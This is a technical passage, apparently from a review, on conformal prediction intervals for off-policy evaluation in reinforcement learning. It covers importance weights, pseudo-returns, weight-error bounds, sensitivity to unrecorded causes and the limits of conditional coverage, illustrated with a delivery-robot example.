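Foffano and colleagues tested the three scores on a simulated shop that holds up to 10 items and decides each day how many to order. Items cost 2 and sell for 4, storing an item costs 2, and the day's demand is random. In one version the average demand is 10 and each order has a fixed cost of 1. In the other the average demand is 6 and the fixed cost is 3. The return is the total profit over 20 or 40 days.

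All the policies follow the best ordering rule part of the time and otherwise order a random amount. The logging policy orders randomly 40 percent of the time, and the target policies do so between 15 and 65 percent of the time. Foffano and colleagues used the empirical weight estimate, aimed for 90 percent coverage, and averaged their results over 30 runs with 2,000 starting states each. For comparison, they estimated the quantiles of the target policy's return directly from the weighted log, using bootstrapping (repeated resampling of the data) but no conformal calibration.

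At 20 days, the single-threshold score kept its 90 percent coverage for every target policy, but its intervals grew as the policies diverged. The two-threshold score and the plain return score had better coverage and shorter intervals. The uncalibrated comparison method gave intervals that were too short and off-center for distant policies. At 40 days, the uncalibrated method's coverage fell quickly as the policies diverged and reached the target only when they were almost the same. The conformal methods did better at both horizons. Foffano and colleagues show coverage and lengths only as plots, so the exact conformal coverage at 40 days is hard to determine.

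The action probabilities show roughly how hard these tests were. For a target policy that is random 30 or 50 percent of the time, the raw trajectory weights reduce the effective sample size to about 50 percent of the actual sample size at 20 days and 25 percent at 40. For one that is random 15 or 65 percent of the time, they reduce it to 1.8 percent at 20 days and 0.03 percent at 40. Foffano and colleagues are right that the horizon matters little when the policies are similar, but a moderate difference makes 40 days very hard.

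The shop's returns take a limited number of values, which also favors the empirical estimate. The regression estimate, which most real logs would need, was not tested because it learned the weights poorly when the policies differed greatly.

### Returns that the log never shows in full

Some processes have no natural end. A patient with a chronic illness goes on generating outcomes after the study stops, and the usual definition of the return is then a discounted sum without limit,

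G = R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …,

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. No log contains such a return, so there is nothing to calibrate on.

Gan and colleagues fill the gap with a pseudo-return. They take k rewards from the log and add a tail drawn at random from a learned model of future returns:

G̃(S_t) = R_t + γR_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}R_{t+k−1} + γ^k · G̃(S_{t+k}).

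With γ = 0.8 and k = 2, logged rewards of 3 and 1 and a sampled tail of 6 give a return of 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 6 = 7.64. The tail has to be a random draw from the model, not the model's average, because averaging would remove the variation the interval is meant to cover.

The model comes from distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean. Gan and colleagues use a version that stores a set of quantiles for each state and action. For each logged step, the method draws the next action from the target policy, adds the reward to the discounted quantiles stored for the next state and that action, and compares the results with the current quantiles. The estimate of the 90 percent quantile moves down a little when a result is below it and up nine times as far when a result is above it, so it settles where nine in ten results are below it.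 Because the method learns from single steps, it doesn't need a weight for a whole trajectory.

Using the quantiles directly as an interval does not guarantee coverage. The algorithm can converge to the wrong distribution, and with continuous states its result depends on the form of the fitted function.

### Resampling short segments

Since a pseudo-return needs only k logged steps, every state in a trajectory can serve as a starting point. A trajectory of 30 steps gives 29 segments of length 2. The weight of a segment has only k action ratios, and one more factor:

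w ∝ [ p_0(s_0) / p_cal(s_0) ] · Π_{h=0..k−1} π*(a_h | s_h) / πb(a_h | s_h).

The factor in brackets corrects for most segments starting in the middle of a trajectory, whereas the new episode starts from an initial state. Gan and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell initial states from later ones and converting its probabilities into a ratio.

The calibration then works as follows.

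1. Draw a few hundred segments at random from the calibration data, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
2. Compute a pseudo-return for each, and score it by its distance from the model's average return for that state.
3. Take the threshold from these scores without further weighting, and add it to and subtract it from the model's average for the new state.
4. Repeat the draw 50 or 100 times and combine the intervals by a vote, as in the repeated version of the one-step matching method.

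The random draw also breaks up the dependence between neighboring segments, though only approximately.

Gan and colleagues resample because ordinary weighted conformal prediction needs the weight of the new case, which here depends on k steps that haven't happened yet. That weight also makes the interval infinite when the log holds too little relevant data. Without it the interval is always finite, even when a few heavily weighted segments make up most of every draw, so an operator should check the effective sample size separately.

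### What the theorem says about the choice of k

Gan and colleagues prove that as the calibration data grow, the coverage is at least 1 − α minus two error terms. One is the weight error, half the average absolute difference between estimated and true segment weights. The other is

√( 2 L γ^k · E[W_1] ),

where L is an upper limit on the probability density of the true return. W_1 is the Wasserstein distance between the learned and the true distribution of returns, meaning the average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. It is taken at the worst state. The factor γ^k is there because the model enters the pseudo-return only through the discounted tail.

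A larger k therefore reduces the model's influence but multiplies more action ratios into the weights. Here is the trade-off for a robot that delivers indefinitely, with the same two policies as before.

| k | Weight of the tail, γ = 0.8 | Weight of the tail, γ = 0.99 | Effective sample, share of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 6% |
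| 5 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.01% |

Three logged steps roughly halve the discount applied to the tail when the discount factor is 0.8, but it takes 69 steps when the factor is 0.99, and by then the importance weights would be useless. The interval for a process with a long horizon therefore depends almost entirely on the learned model, whatever the value of k.

The theorem is more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. Suppose returns are normal with a standard deviation of 2.5, so L is about 0.16, and the learned distribution is off by 0.5. With γ = 0.8 and perfect weights, the guaranteed coverage of a 90 percent interval is only 54 percent at k = 1 and 67 percent at k = 5. More calibration data would not improve these figures, because the second term depends only on the model. The theorem also requires the return to have a density, so it doesn't cover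 discrete returns.

### Tests with 30-step logs

Gan and colleagues ran their main tests on trajectories of 30 steps, with γ = 0.8, a 90 percent target and k from 1 to 5. One test has two states and 400 trajectories, and the other has a continuous state with two components and 200 trajectories. They report 50 repetitions in the main text and 100 in the appendix. Coverage was close to 90 percent in both tests, with and without a change of policy, while the learned quantiles alone covered too little.

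For the two-state test they also give figures for k up to 8. These are the results with a change of policy.

| k | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 8.13 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 8.47 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 8.90 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 9.26 |

Gan and colleagues therefore recommend k = 2 or 3. They attribute the excess coverage at larger k to the weights becoming harder to estimate and the calibration segments becoming harder to keep nearly independent. The action ratios can't be the main cause, because coverage also rises, from 0.87 to 0.94, when the policy does not change and there are no ratios to estimate.

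The test also provides little evidence about large changes of policy. The logging policy leaves the two states with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, and the target policy with 0.5 and 0.7. The policies are so similar that weighting by the action ratios still gives an effective sample size of about two thirds of the actual one at k = 8, compared with 0.9 percent for the robot at k = 5.

The vote in step 4 uses a parameter ξ, the share of intervals that must exclude a value before the combined interval excludes it. Gan and colleagues chose ξ by checking coverage on simulated trajectories long enough to show the full return, which an analyst with a real log could not do. In the two-state test, a poor choice mostly makes the interval longer. With k = 2 and a change of policy, coverage fell from 0.96 at ξ = 0.1 to 0.91 at ξ = 0.9, and length fell from 10.17 to 8.07.

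Gan and colleagues also compared the pseudo-return method with Foffano and colleagues' method on the two-state problem, with a fixed horizon of 20 steps. Over 100 repetitions, the pseudo-return method had better coverage and shorter intervals. But they estimated the weights for Foffano and colleagues' method by linear regression, which is restrictive because those weights can vary steeply with the return. A more flexible regression might have narrowed the gap, although the instability that Foffano and colleagues describe would remain.

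The hardest test is Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the flag, and γ is 0.99. The logging policy mixes 30 percent of a trained policy with 70 percent random actions, and the target policy lowers the trained policy's share to 20 percent. Over 50 repetitions, coverage was close to 90 percent, though the intervals varied more than in the other tests.

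Gan and colleagues estimated the return model in this test from simulated runs of the target policy, not from the log, to show that their calibration can be added to any model. The result supports the calibration step, but an operator who could simulate the target policy would not need off-policy prediction. With γ = 0.99 and k at most 5, the tail makes up at least 95 percent of the weight, so the test does not show how well the method would do on this problem with a model learned from the log alone.

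## Estimating the weights and what errors cost

Weighted intervals cover the new outcome at the stated rate if the weights are correct, but an analyst usually has to estimate at least part of them. A weight can depend on the target policy, the logging policy and the distribution of outcomes under each action.

The analyst knows the target policy exactly, because it is the rule under consideration. The logging probabilities are recorded if a program drew the actions at random. If doctors or dispatchers chose the actions, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities by fitting a model that predicts the action from the context. The outcome distributions are almost never known.

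The methods differ in how much is left to estimate when the logging probabilities are on record.

| Method | Still to estimate |
|---|---|
| Matching actions, for a single decision | Nothing |
| Weighting by action, for one decision or a whole episode | Nothing |
| Weighting by outcome | The outcome distribution under each action |
| Weighting by an episode's start and return | The average trajectory weight for each such pair |
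| Resampling short segments | The ratio of starting states and a model of future returns |

### A floor on coverage

Let ŵ be weights that the analyst fitted on the training data and scaled so that they average 1 over cases from the logging policy. The weight error is

Δ_w = ½ · E_πb | ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y) |,

where w is the true weight. The interval built with ŵ then satisfies

P(the interval contains the new outcome) ≥ 1 − α − Δ_w.

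Lei and Candès proved this for a change in contexts, and Taufiq and colleagues extended it to a change of policy. The proof has four steps.

1. Multiply the density of logged cases by ŵ. Because ŵ averages 1, the result is again a probability distribution, which we can call the implied distribution.
2. For the implied distribution, ŵ is the exact weight. If the new case came from it, the theorem for known weights would give coverage of at least 1 − α.
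3. The new case really comes from the target policy, whose density is w times that of the log. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the total absolute difference between their densities, which here is Δ_w.
4. For any given calibration data, "the interval contains the outcome" is one such event. Its probability under the target policy is therefore at most Δ_w lower than under the implied distribution, and this remains true after averaging over calibration data.

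If the weights are wrong, the interval is therefore valid for a distribution other than the target, and Δ_w measures how far apart the two distributions are.

The same argument also gives an upper bound on coverage. If the scores have no ties and the average of ŵ^r is finite for some r ≥ 2, coverage is at most 1 − α + Δ_w + c · n^(1/r − 1), where c depends on r and on an upper bound for that average. When r = 2, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

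### The robot with a wrong logging policy

Suppose the operator believes that the logging policy took the fast route 30 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20. The estimated weight is then 0.065/0.085 = 0.765 for a cost up to 10 and 0.035/0.015 = 2.33 for a higher cost, instead of 0.722 and 3.5. These weights average 0.9 × 0.765 + 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.92 over the log, and dividing by 0.92 gives 0.830 and 2.53. The weight error is

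Δ_w = ½ (0.9 × |0.830 − 0.722| + 0.1 × |2.53 − 3.5|) = 0.097.

The guaranteed coverage of a 90 percent bound therefore falls to 80 percent, though the actual loss of coverage is smaller. In the implied distribution, 25 percent of deliveries cost more than 10, instead of 35 percent. With a long log, the bound drops from 17.1 to about 16.05, which covers 86 percent of deliveries under the target policy.

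The same mistake affects weights computed per action differently. They become 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for a slow delivery and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for a fast one, so after rescaling the implied share of fast deliveries is 58 percent instead of 70. The table also includes a shift of five independent deliveries, for which the correct bound is about 59.

| Weights | Δ_w | Guaranteed coverage | Bound with a long log | Actual coverage |
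|---|---|---|---|---|
| By outcome, one delivery | 0.097 | 80% | 16.05 | 86% |
| By action, one delivery | 0.124 | 78% | 16.5 | 88% |
| By action, five deliveries | 0.231 | 67% | about 55 | about 84% |

For a single delivery, the action weights have the larger error but the better coverage. Their Δ_w includes every error in the mix of routes, even those that don't affect the bound, such as confusing a cheap fast delivery with a cheap slow one. The error in the distribution of costs alone is only 0.062. The outcome weights have worse coverage because they use the wrong 30 percent a second time, to guess which route a cheap delivery took, while the action weights take the route from the log.

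An error in the other direction makes the bound too high. If the operator believes the figure is 10 percent, Δ_w is 0.18 and the guaranteed coverage is only 72 percent, but the resulting bound of 18.1 covers 93 percent of deliveries.

With 1,000 logged deliveries and no contexts, an estimate from a simple count would typically be off from the true 20 percent by 1.3 points, which gives a Δ_w of about 0.015. An error of ten points is more realistic when the probabilities depend on the context, because that is the typical error for a kind of situation that occurs only 16 times in the log.

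### Why the weights must average 1

Taufiq and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their theorem statement. Their proof in the appendix assumes without loss of generality that the weights average 1. This assumption does not change the interval, because a constant factor in the weights cancels there, but the factor does not cancel in Δ_w.

Omitting the rescaling can make the coverage floor too high. The robot's weight error is 0.077 without rescaling and 0.097 with it, so the floor for a 75 percent bound is 67.3 percent without rescaling and 65.3 percent with it. The operator would get a bound of about 10.1 from a long log, and that bound covers 65.4 percent of deliveries. The printed floor is therefore wrong here, while the rescaled floor is only 0.1 percentage points below the actual coverage.

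Gan and colleagues include the rescaling in their theorem for long episodes. Unlike the lower bound here, theirs holds only in the limit of a large calibration set.

### Why the log does not reveal the weight error

Δ_w depends on the true weight of each case, so an analyst who has to estimate the weights cannot compute it. The robot's operator could closely approximate the true weights by counting routes, but this is not possible when the context is a full patient file.

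The average of the estimated weights is a partial check, because true weights average 1. Under the 30 percent mistake, the outcome weights average 0.92 and the action weights 0.81. With 1,000 deliveries, random variation in these averages is only a few hundredths, so the operator would notice that something is wrong. But weights that average 1 can still be wrong, because overestimates for some cases can cancel underestimates for others.

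If the logging probabilities are on record, an analyst can at least compare two sets of outcome weights. The true outcome weight is the best prediction of the action weight from the context and outcome, so the set with the smaller squared prediction error on fresh data is probably closer to the true weights. For the robot, the true outcome weights have an average squared error of 0.87, and those from the 30 percent mistake have an error of 1.01. The 0.87 is all noise, because the cost of a cheap delivery doesn't reveal its route. An analyst who sees only the 1.01 can't tell how much of it is noise, so they can't convert it to a value of Δ_w.

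### When the outcome model is wrong

Different errors in the outcome model can have different effects, as in these two examples of wrong models for the robot's slow route. In both examples, the analyst knows that the logging policy takes the fast route 20 percent of the time.

Suppose the analyst believes that slow deliveries cost between 0 and 12.5, when the true range is 0 to 10. The weights still average 1, and Δ_w is 0.068. But the weights are wrong only for costs up to 12.5, far below the bound, so the bound stays at 17.1 and covers 90 percent.

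Suppose instead that the analyst correctly believes most slow deliveries cost up to 10, but wrongly believes that 5 percent of them cost between 10 and 20. The weight error is again 0.068. Under this model, some of the expensive deliveries come from the slow route, which the target policy uses less, so their weight falls from 3.5 to 2.6. The bound drops to 16.4 and covers 88 percent.

Other errors do not affect the weights. If the model overestimates the probability of costs between 2 and 3 by a fifth on both routes, and underestimates the probability of costs between 4 and 5 by a fifth on both, the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the weight and cancels. Taufiq and colleagues prove more generally that any error that depends on the context and outcome but not on the action leaves the weights exactly right, provided that the distorted densities need the same normalization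 for every action.

They also show that even when errors do not cancel, if the logging policy is known and the modeled density is always within a factor G of the true one, Δ_w is at most G² − 1. Their argument supports a bound half as large, even after rescaling. With the halved bound, a density that is right to within 10 percent everywhere gives a Δ_w of at most 0.105 and a coverage floor of just under 80 percent. Such accuracy is hard to reach in the tails, where data are scarce and the ends of the interval lie.

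### Which method is more sensitive?

Taufiq and colleagues argue that conformal calibration makes an interval less sensitive to errors in the outcome model, while Zhang and colleagues call the same method sensitive to those errors. Both support their claims with experiments, but they compare the method with different alternatives.

Taufiq and colleagues compare their method with sampling directly from the fitted model. Direct sampling gave coverage below the target in their four-action simulation. In their test on website recommendations, it covered too much, between 96 and 99 percent depending on the target policy, while their method stayed close to 90 percent. The fitted model seems to have described the outcomes badly but distorted them in similar ways for each action, so the weights were less affected.

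Zhang and colleagues compare outcome weighting with their own matching method, which does not use an outcome density. In a test with 500 calibration cases, outcome weighting reached the target of 90 percent coverage when the outcome model was correct but fell short when it was wrong, while matching reached the target in both cases. They repeated the comparison on Taufiq and colleagues' four-action simulation and again found outcome weighting more sensitive to errors in the outcome model.

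These tests show that a bad enough model breaks the outcome weights, but they show little about how bad a typical model is. In the first test, Zhang and colleagues produced the wrong model by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the true distribution function, whose values also lie between 0 and 1. Few fitted models would be that far off. In the four-action comparison, both methods had a correctly specified model of the logging policy. This favors matching, whose weights need no other model. Neither test shows how the methods compare when the model of the logging policy is wrong.

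Both claims can therefore be true. Outcome weighting is less sensitive to model errors than direct simulation, but more sensitive than a method without an outcome model. If the logging probabilities were recorded, matching or weighting by action is safer, though it leaves a smaller effective sample. If they were not recorded, every method depends on a model of the logging policy, and outcome weighting adds a second model that can be wrong.

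The classification tests of Taufiq and colleagues give some idea of how much errors in each model affect coverage. Across six datasets and seven target policies, coverage ranged from 90 to 95 percent with an estimated logging policy and from 88 to 92 percent with the true one. Using the true policy usually brought coverage closer to 90 percent, but it also removed an error that had been making the sets larger. Coverage was then only 88 percent for one target policy on the letter-recognition data, presumably because of errors in the outcome model.

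A long interval doesn't mean the weights are accurate. In the test with continuous doses, when the target policy gave doses 2.5 higher than the logging policy, intervals with estimated weights were longer on average than those with true weights (8.45 versus 8.07) but covered fewer outcomes.

### Capping large weights

A few very large weights can dominate the threshold, so analysts often cap them. Taufiq describes how capping reduces variance but adds bias in estimates of an average outcome. For a prediction interval, the bias is a loss of coverage.

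Suppose the operator knows the robot's outcome weights and caps them at 2. The effective sample size of 1,000 deliveries rises from about 590 to 830. A finite 90 percent bound now requires about 22 logged deliveries on average instead of 32, because a new delivery can add a weight of at most 2. But the cap also reduces the share of costs above 10 in the implied distribution to 24 percent. Δ_w is 0.115, the bound falls to 15.75, and its coverage falls to 85 percent.

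Unlike other weight errors, the error from capping has a limit that can be estimated from the log. When the weights are known, a cap can only remove probability, so Δ_w is at most 1 minus the average of the capped weights. For the robot that average is 0.9 × 0.722 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.85, so the limit is 0.15. The average is easy to estimate because no capped weight is large. An operator could compensate for the loss by building the interval with a smaller error rate, but only if the limit is smaller than α. A 90 percent bound has α = 0.1, so a cap of 2 is too low.

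Capping is riskier for long episodes. Suppose the operator caps the weights for shifts of five deliveries at 56, the weight of a shift with four fast routes. The effective sample size of 2,000 shifts then rises from 18 to about 62. But shifts with five fast deliveries, which make up 17 percent of the target policy's shifts, make up only 2 percent of the distribution implied by the capped weights, and Δ_w is 0.147. Without the cap, the bound would be infinite, and the operator could tell that the log holds too little relevant data. The cap makes the bound finite, but the log still has the same data.

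### Estimating the weights directly

Taufiq and colleagues also propose a way to estimate outcome weights without an outcome model. Their method is the regression that Foffano and colleagues later used for whole episodes, but with the action ratio in place of the trajectory weight. A network should learn the ratios for a single decision more easily because they are less extreme than trajectory weights, but Taufiq and colleagues left testing this to future work.

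The method still requires the logging probabilities. With the mistaken 30 percent, a perfect regression would learn weights of 0.64 for cheap deliveries and 2.33 for expensive ones. The bound would be 16.5, with coverage of 88 percent, the same as with action weights. This coverage is higher than the outcome model's 86 percent because the regression learns from the logged routes how often cheap deliveries took each route.

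### Combining a model of the logging policy with a model of the scores

Doubly robust methods use two models and stay approximately valid if either one is right. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) develops such a method for changes in the contexts. The same idea applies to a change of policy.

Let F(q | x, a) be the probability that the score is at most q after action a in context x, and let F̂ be a model of it. An analyst can estimate the coverage of a threshold q as the average over the calibration data of

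Σ_a π*(a | X_i) F̂(q | X_i, a) + ŵ_i · [ 1(s_i ≤ q) − F̂(q | X_i, A_i) ],

where ŵ_i is the action weight and 1(s_i ≤ q) is 1 if the score is at most q and 0 otherwise. The sum at the start is what the model predicts for the target policy. The term in brackets corrects the model by its errors on the logged cases. The threshold is the smallest q for which the estimate reaches 1 − α.

With a long log, the remaining error in the estimated coverage is the average of

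Σ_a π*(a | X) · (πb(a | X)/π̂b(a | X) − 1) · (F(q | X, a) − F̂(q | X, a)).

Each term multiplies the error of one model by the error of the other. The total is zero if either model is right, and small if both are nearly right.

Suppose the operator again believes the figure is 30 percent, and also that fast deliveries cost at most 19 instead of 20. The score is the cost itself.

| Method | 90% bound with a long log | Actual coverage |
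|---|---|---|
| Cost model alone | 16.3 | 87% |
| Action weights alone | 16.5 | 88% |
| Both combined | 16.8 | 89% |

The score model is easier to fit than an outcome density, because for a given q it only has to predict whether the score is below q. But the combined method has no finite-sample guarantee, so even with known logging probabilities its coverage is only approximately 1 − α, whereas weighted conformal prediction by action is exact. The combined method is therefore most useful when the logging policy is unknown and the log is long.

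Lei and Candès's method has a different kind of double robustness, for a single fixed action. If the quantile model is correct, 90 percent of scores are below 0 in every context, so the threshold is close to 0 even if the analyst weights the contexts badly. Taufiq and colleagues point out that their own theorem on coverage in a given context lacks this property, because learning the target policy's quantiles from the logged data already requires good weights.

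The paper also tested intervals built by fitting the quantiles with estimated weights and skipping the calibration. In its four-action simulation, these intervals covered 82 percent when the policy did not change and 70 percent after the largest change. The weights can't be the main reason for the 82 percent, because they should all be close to 1 when the policy does not change, so the quantile model itself must have been poor.

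### Causes missing from the log

All of this assumes that the log records every cause that influences both the action and the outcome. If it doesn't, the analyst can estimate the logging probabilities perfectly for each recorded context and still have the wrong weights, and more data won't fix them. The analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

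*Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) and *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) do this for conformal intervals. Both express the strength of the unrecorded cause as a number Γ ≥ 1. The odds of an action given everything that influenced it may differ from the odds given the recorded context by a factor of at most Γ. Γ = 1 means there is no unrecorded cause.

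For the robot, the odds of the fast route are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With Γ = 2, they may lie anywhere between 0.125 and 0.5, depending on something like the weather. The probability of the fast route is then between 11 and 33 percent, and its inverse is between 3 and 9 instead of 5.

The analyst does not know where in this range each case's weight lies, and so assumes the worst. For each candidate threshold, cases with scores above it get their largest weight and cases below it get their smallest. The chosen threshold is the smallest candidate at which the cases above it, including the new case, hold at most a share α of the total weight. The interval then covers the new case's return with probability at least 1 − α for any unrecorded cause within the limit Γ, if the logging probabilities given the recorded context are correct.

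Both papers study a treatment's effect on one person, but the worst-case weights also work for the operator's mixed policy. With Γ = 2 and a long log, the bound on the cost of the next delivery rises from 17.1 to 18.8.

The right value of Γ can't be estimated from the log, so Jin, Ren and Candès instead report, for each person, the smallest Γ at which the evidence for a treatment effect disappears. If the robot's operator can accept a 90 percent bound of up to 18, the corresponding Γ is about 1.3. The policy remains acceptable as long as the unrecorded cause keeps the probability of the fast route between about 16 and 25 percent.

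Whether that is plausible depends on how the dispatcher made decisions. If the dispatcher always chose the slow route in the rain, the probability of the fast route on wet days was 0, and no finite Γ is large enough.

Unrecorded causes are harder to bound in long episodes, because the uncertainty in the weights multiplies with each decision. With Γ = 2, the largest possible weight of a fast delivery is three times the smallest, and for a shift of five fast deliveries it is 243 times the smallest. For sequences of decisions, Taufiq instead derives bounds that hold for unrecorded causes of any strength. He uses them to test digital twins, which are simulators of a particular real system such as a patient's body, by looking for predictions that fall outside the bounds.

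## What a 90 percent guarantee averages over

Even with exact weights, the 90 percent in a coverage guarantee is an average over contexts, the logs the operator might have collected, and the outcomes of new episodes. The operator has only one log, and may care mostly about one kind of day or the worst failures. Coverage in those cases can be far from 90 percent.

### Clear days and wet days

Suppose that it rains on 10 percent of days and that rain adds 15 to the cost of every delivery. Each policy chooses routes with the same probabilities as before, whatever the weather. If the operator ignores the weather, a long log gives a 90 percent bound of about 19.1. This bound holds for 97 percent of deliveries on clear days but only 27 percent on wet days. The average is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 27 = 90 percent, so the guarantee holds even though the bound is usually wrong when it rains.

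The marginal coverage here is 90 percent, but the conditional coverage is 97 or 27 percent, depending on the weather. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95 percent of all patients but fail for every patient under 25. This can happen if the predictions hold for more than 95 percent of the older patients.

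Coverage can be uneven even when the context has no effect on the outcome. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the context and the outcome are independent standard normal variables, so the same interval would suit every context. But the smallest region that contains 90 percent of context-outcome pairs is a circle with a radius of about 2.15. Prediction intervals taken from this circle cover the outcome 97 percent of the time at a context of 0, 56 percent of the time at a context of 2, and never at contexts more than 2.15 from 0.

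The score largely determines how even the coverage is. If the operator's model correctly predicts a 90 percent quantile of 17.1 for clear days and 32.1 for wet days, a single threshold close to 0 gives 90 percent coverage on both kinds of day. The guarantee holds whether or not the model is this accurate, so the operator can't use it to judge the model's accuracy.

### Why no method can promise 90 percent in every context

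Vovk (2012, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*) and Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution.

Suppose the context is the temperature at the start of a delivery, and some method covers at least 90 percent of outcomes at every temperature, whatever the distribution. If a range around 12 degrees is so narrow that only one delivery in a million starts within it, a log of 1,000 deliveries has a 99.9 percent chance of containing none from that range.

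Suppose a second world differs from the real one only inside this range, where costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to a million. The method has to cover 90 percent of those costs, so its interval at 12 degrees must be at least 900,000 long on average. But a log from the second world looks exactly like a log from the real one 99.9 percent of the time, so the interval must be almost as long on average in the real world. The million was arbitrary and could be any larger number, so the average length must be infinite. The same argument works at any temperature.

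In Vovk's version, the interval is infinitely long with a probability of at least 90 percent. A useless method that ignores the data, returning every possible outcome 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, achieves exactly this. If costs cannot exceed 20, the argument gives an average length of at least 18, which is nearly as uninformative.

The argument fails for contexts that recur, such as wet and clear days, because the log contains cases with exactly the same context. It also fails if the analyst assumes a particular form for the data. Vovk notes that useful intervals with conditional coverage exist for linear models with normal errors. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals that bound the mean or median outcome in a given context instead of a single outcome.

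Barber and colleagues asked whether it would be easier to guarantee 90 percent coverage only in groups that make up at least 10 percent of cases. A bound with 99 percent marginal coverage is enough, because it fails for 1 percent of all cases, and even if all those failures fell in one group of 10 percent, that group would still have 90 percent coverage. For the robot, requiring 99 percent coverage raises the bound from 17.1 to 19.7, and the highest possible value for a delivery is 20.

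Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better when the context is continuous and the groups can be any sets of contexts. Suppose the exact starting time of a delivery determines its cost, but so erratically that the costs look random. No two logged deliveries start at the same instant, so the pattern can't be learned from the log. The most expensive 10 percent of deliveries then form a group of contexts, and the bound must hold for 90 percent of them. If it also holds for all the cheaper deliveries, it holds for 99 percent of the total.

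### Groups chosen in advance

Vovk's method can guarantee coverage in each of a few fixed groups by comparing a new case only with calibration cases from the same group. The usual proof then applies within each group. For the robot, the method gives a bound of 17.1 on clear days and 32.1 on wet days. The operator can also choose a different error rate for each group, such as a stricter one for wet days if a late warning does more harm then.

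Taufiq and colleagues propose the same approach for a change of policy, applying their weighted method to each group separately. They also group by outcome. On the ranking data, they built prediction sets that contain the true relevance score at least 90 percent of the time for each value of that score, which their standard sets may not do. Grouping by outcome suits categories such as relevance scores, but it makes no sense for an upper bound on cost, because a 90 percent bound is designed to be wrong for the most expensive 10 percent of deliveries.

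Dividing the data into groups leaves less data for each bound. If the operator divides 1,000 deliveries into 50 groups, each group has about 20, fewer than the 32 that a finite 90 percent bound needs on average after the robot's change of policy.

Groups may overlap, since a delivery can be made on a wet day and in the morning. For each sufficiently large group that contains the new context, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold at a slightly stricter level, then use the largest threshold. This works for any collection of groups, but the intervals become very wide if the collection is too rich. They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For example, if each group is the set of contexts within some distance of a center, the VC dimension is d + 1, where d is the number of variables in a context.

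For exchangeable data and a log of n cases, the requirement is as hard to meet as covering every group if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2. The intervals are close to the best of their form if the dimension is well below δm/log²m, where m is the number of calibration cases and δ is the smallest share of cases that counts as a group. With 10,000 calibration cases and groups of at least 10 percent, δm/log²m is about 12. Ten context variables give a dimension of 11, so even this fairly large log is at best a borderline case.

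### Coverage under a range of shifts

A more flexible goal replaces the groups with functions of the context. The requirement is

E[ h(X) · ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α) ) ] = 0

for every function h in a chosen class, where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) credits this formulation to two groups of researchers, one led by Deng and one by Gibbs. If h is always 1, the condition is marginal coverage. If h is 1 on wet days and 0 otherwise, it is coverage on wet days. A function that is never negative acts as a weight, so the condition then guarantees coverage after the mix of contexts shifts in proportion to h. Requiring it for every function would again mean coverage in every context, so the class has to be limited.

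Suppose the operator records rainfall in millimeters and chooses all functions of the form a + b × rainfall. The threshold can then be a line, c + d × rainfall, which the operator fits to the scores by quantile regression at the 90 percent level. At the best fit, about 10 percent of the scores lie above the line, and those deliveries account for about 10 percent of the total rainfall. The bound therefore holds for 90 percent of deliveries in an ordinary season, and also in a season where days become more common in proportion to their rainfall. It may still be wrong most of the time at a particular amount of rain.

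The line fits the logged scores slightly better than it will fit a new score. To get an exact guarantee, the operator refits the line with the new case included, once for each candidate score, as in full conformal prediction.

### Conditional coverage with a very long log

Taufiq and colleagues prove that their intervals can approach 90 percent coverage in nearly every context as the training and calibration data grow. For any margin, such as two percentage points, the share of contexts where coverage falls short by more than that margin goes to zero. The result requires three things:

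- The weight error goes to zero.
- The density of the target policy's outcomes near the ends of the ideal interval stays between two positive constants.
- The quantile estimates in the score converge to the true quantiles under the target policy.

Taufiq and colleagues call the last assumption rather strong, because estimating these quantiles from the other policy's log requires good weights. Their experiments used unweighted quantiles, so the assumption fails there whenever the quantiles differ between the two policies.

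The failure can be large even with unlimited data. Suppose that half of all deliveries take place at night, when the roads are empty and both routes cost 0 to 10, and that daytime costs are the same as before. At night, the 90 percent quantile of the cost is 9 under both policies. By day, it is 10 in the logged data and 17.1 under the target policy. With a perfect model of the logged quantiles and exact weights, the threshold added to each logged quantile is 4.3. The resulting bound is 14.3 by day, which covers 80 percent of deliveries, and 13.3 at night, which covers all of them.

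The methods that select matching cases avoid this problem. Wan and colleagues prove that their interval approaches the ideal one if the quantile estimates are consistent, as Zhang and colleagues did for theirs.

### Running only the episodes that look safe

Suppose the operator runs a delivery only if its 90 percent bound is below a limit. More than 10 percent of the deliveries that run may exceed the limit, because the guarantee averages over all deliveries and the operator has selected those with low bounds. Some bounds are low because the delivery is cheap, and others because the model underestimates the cost.

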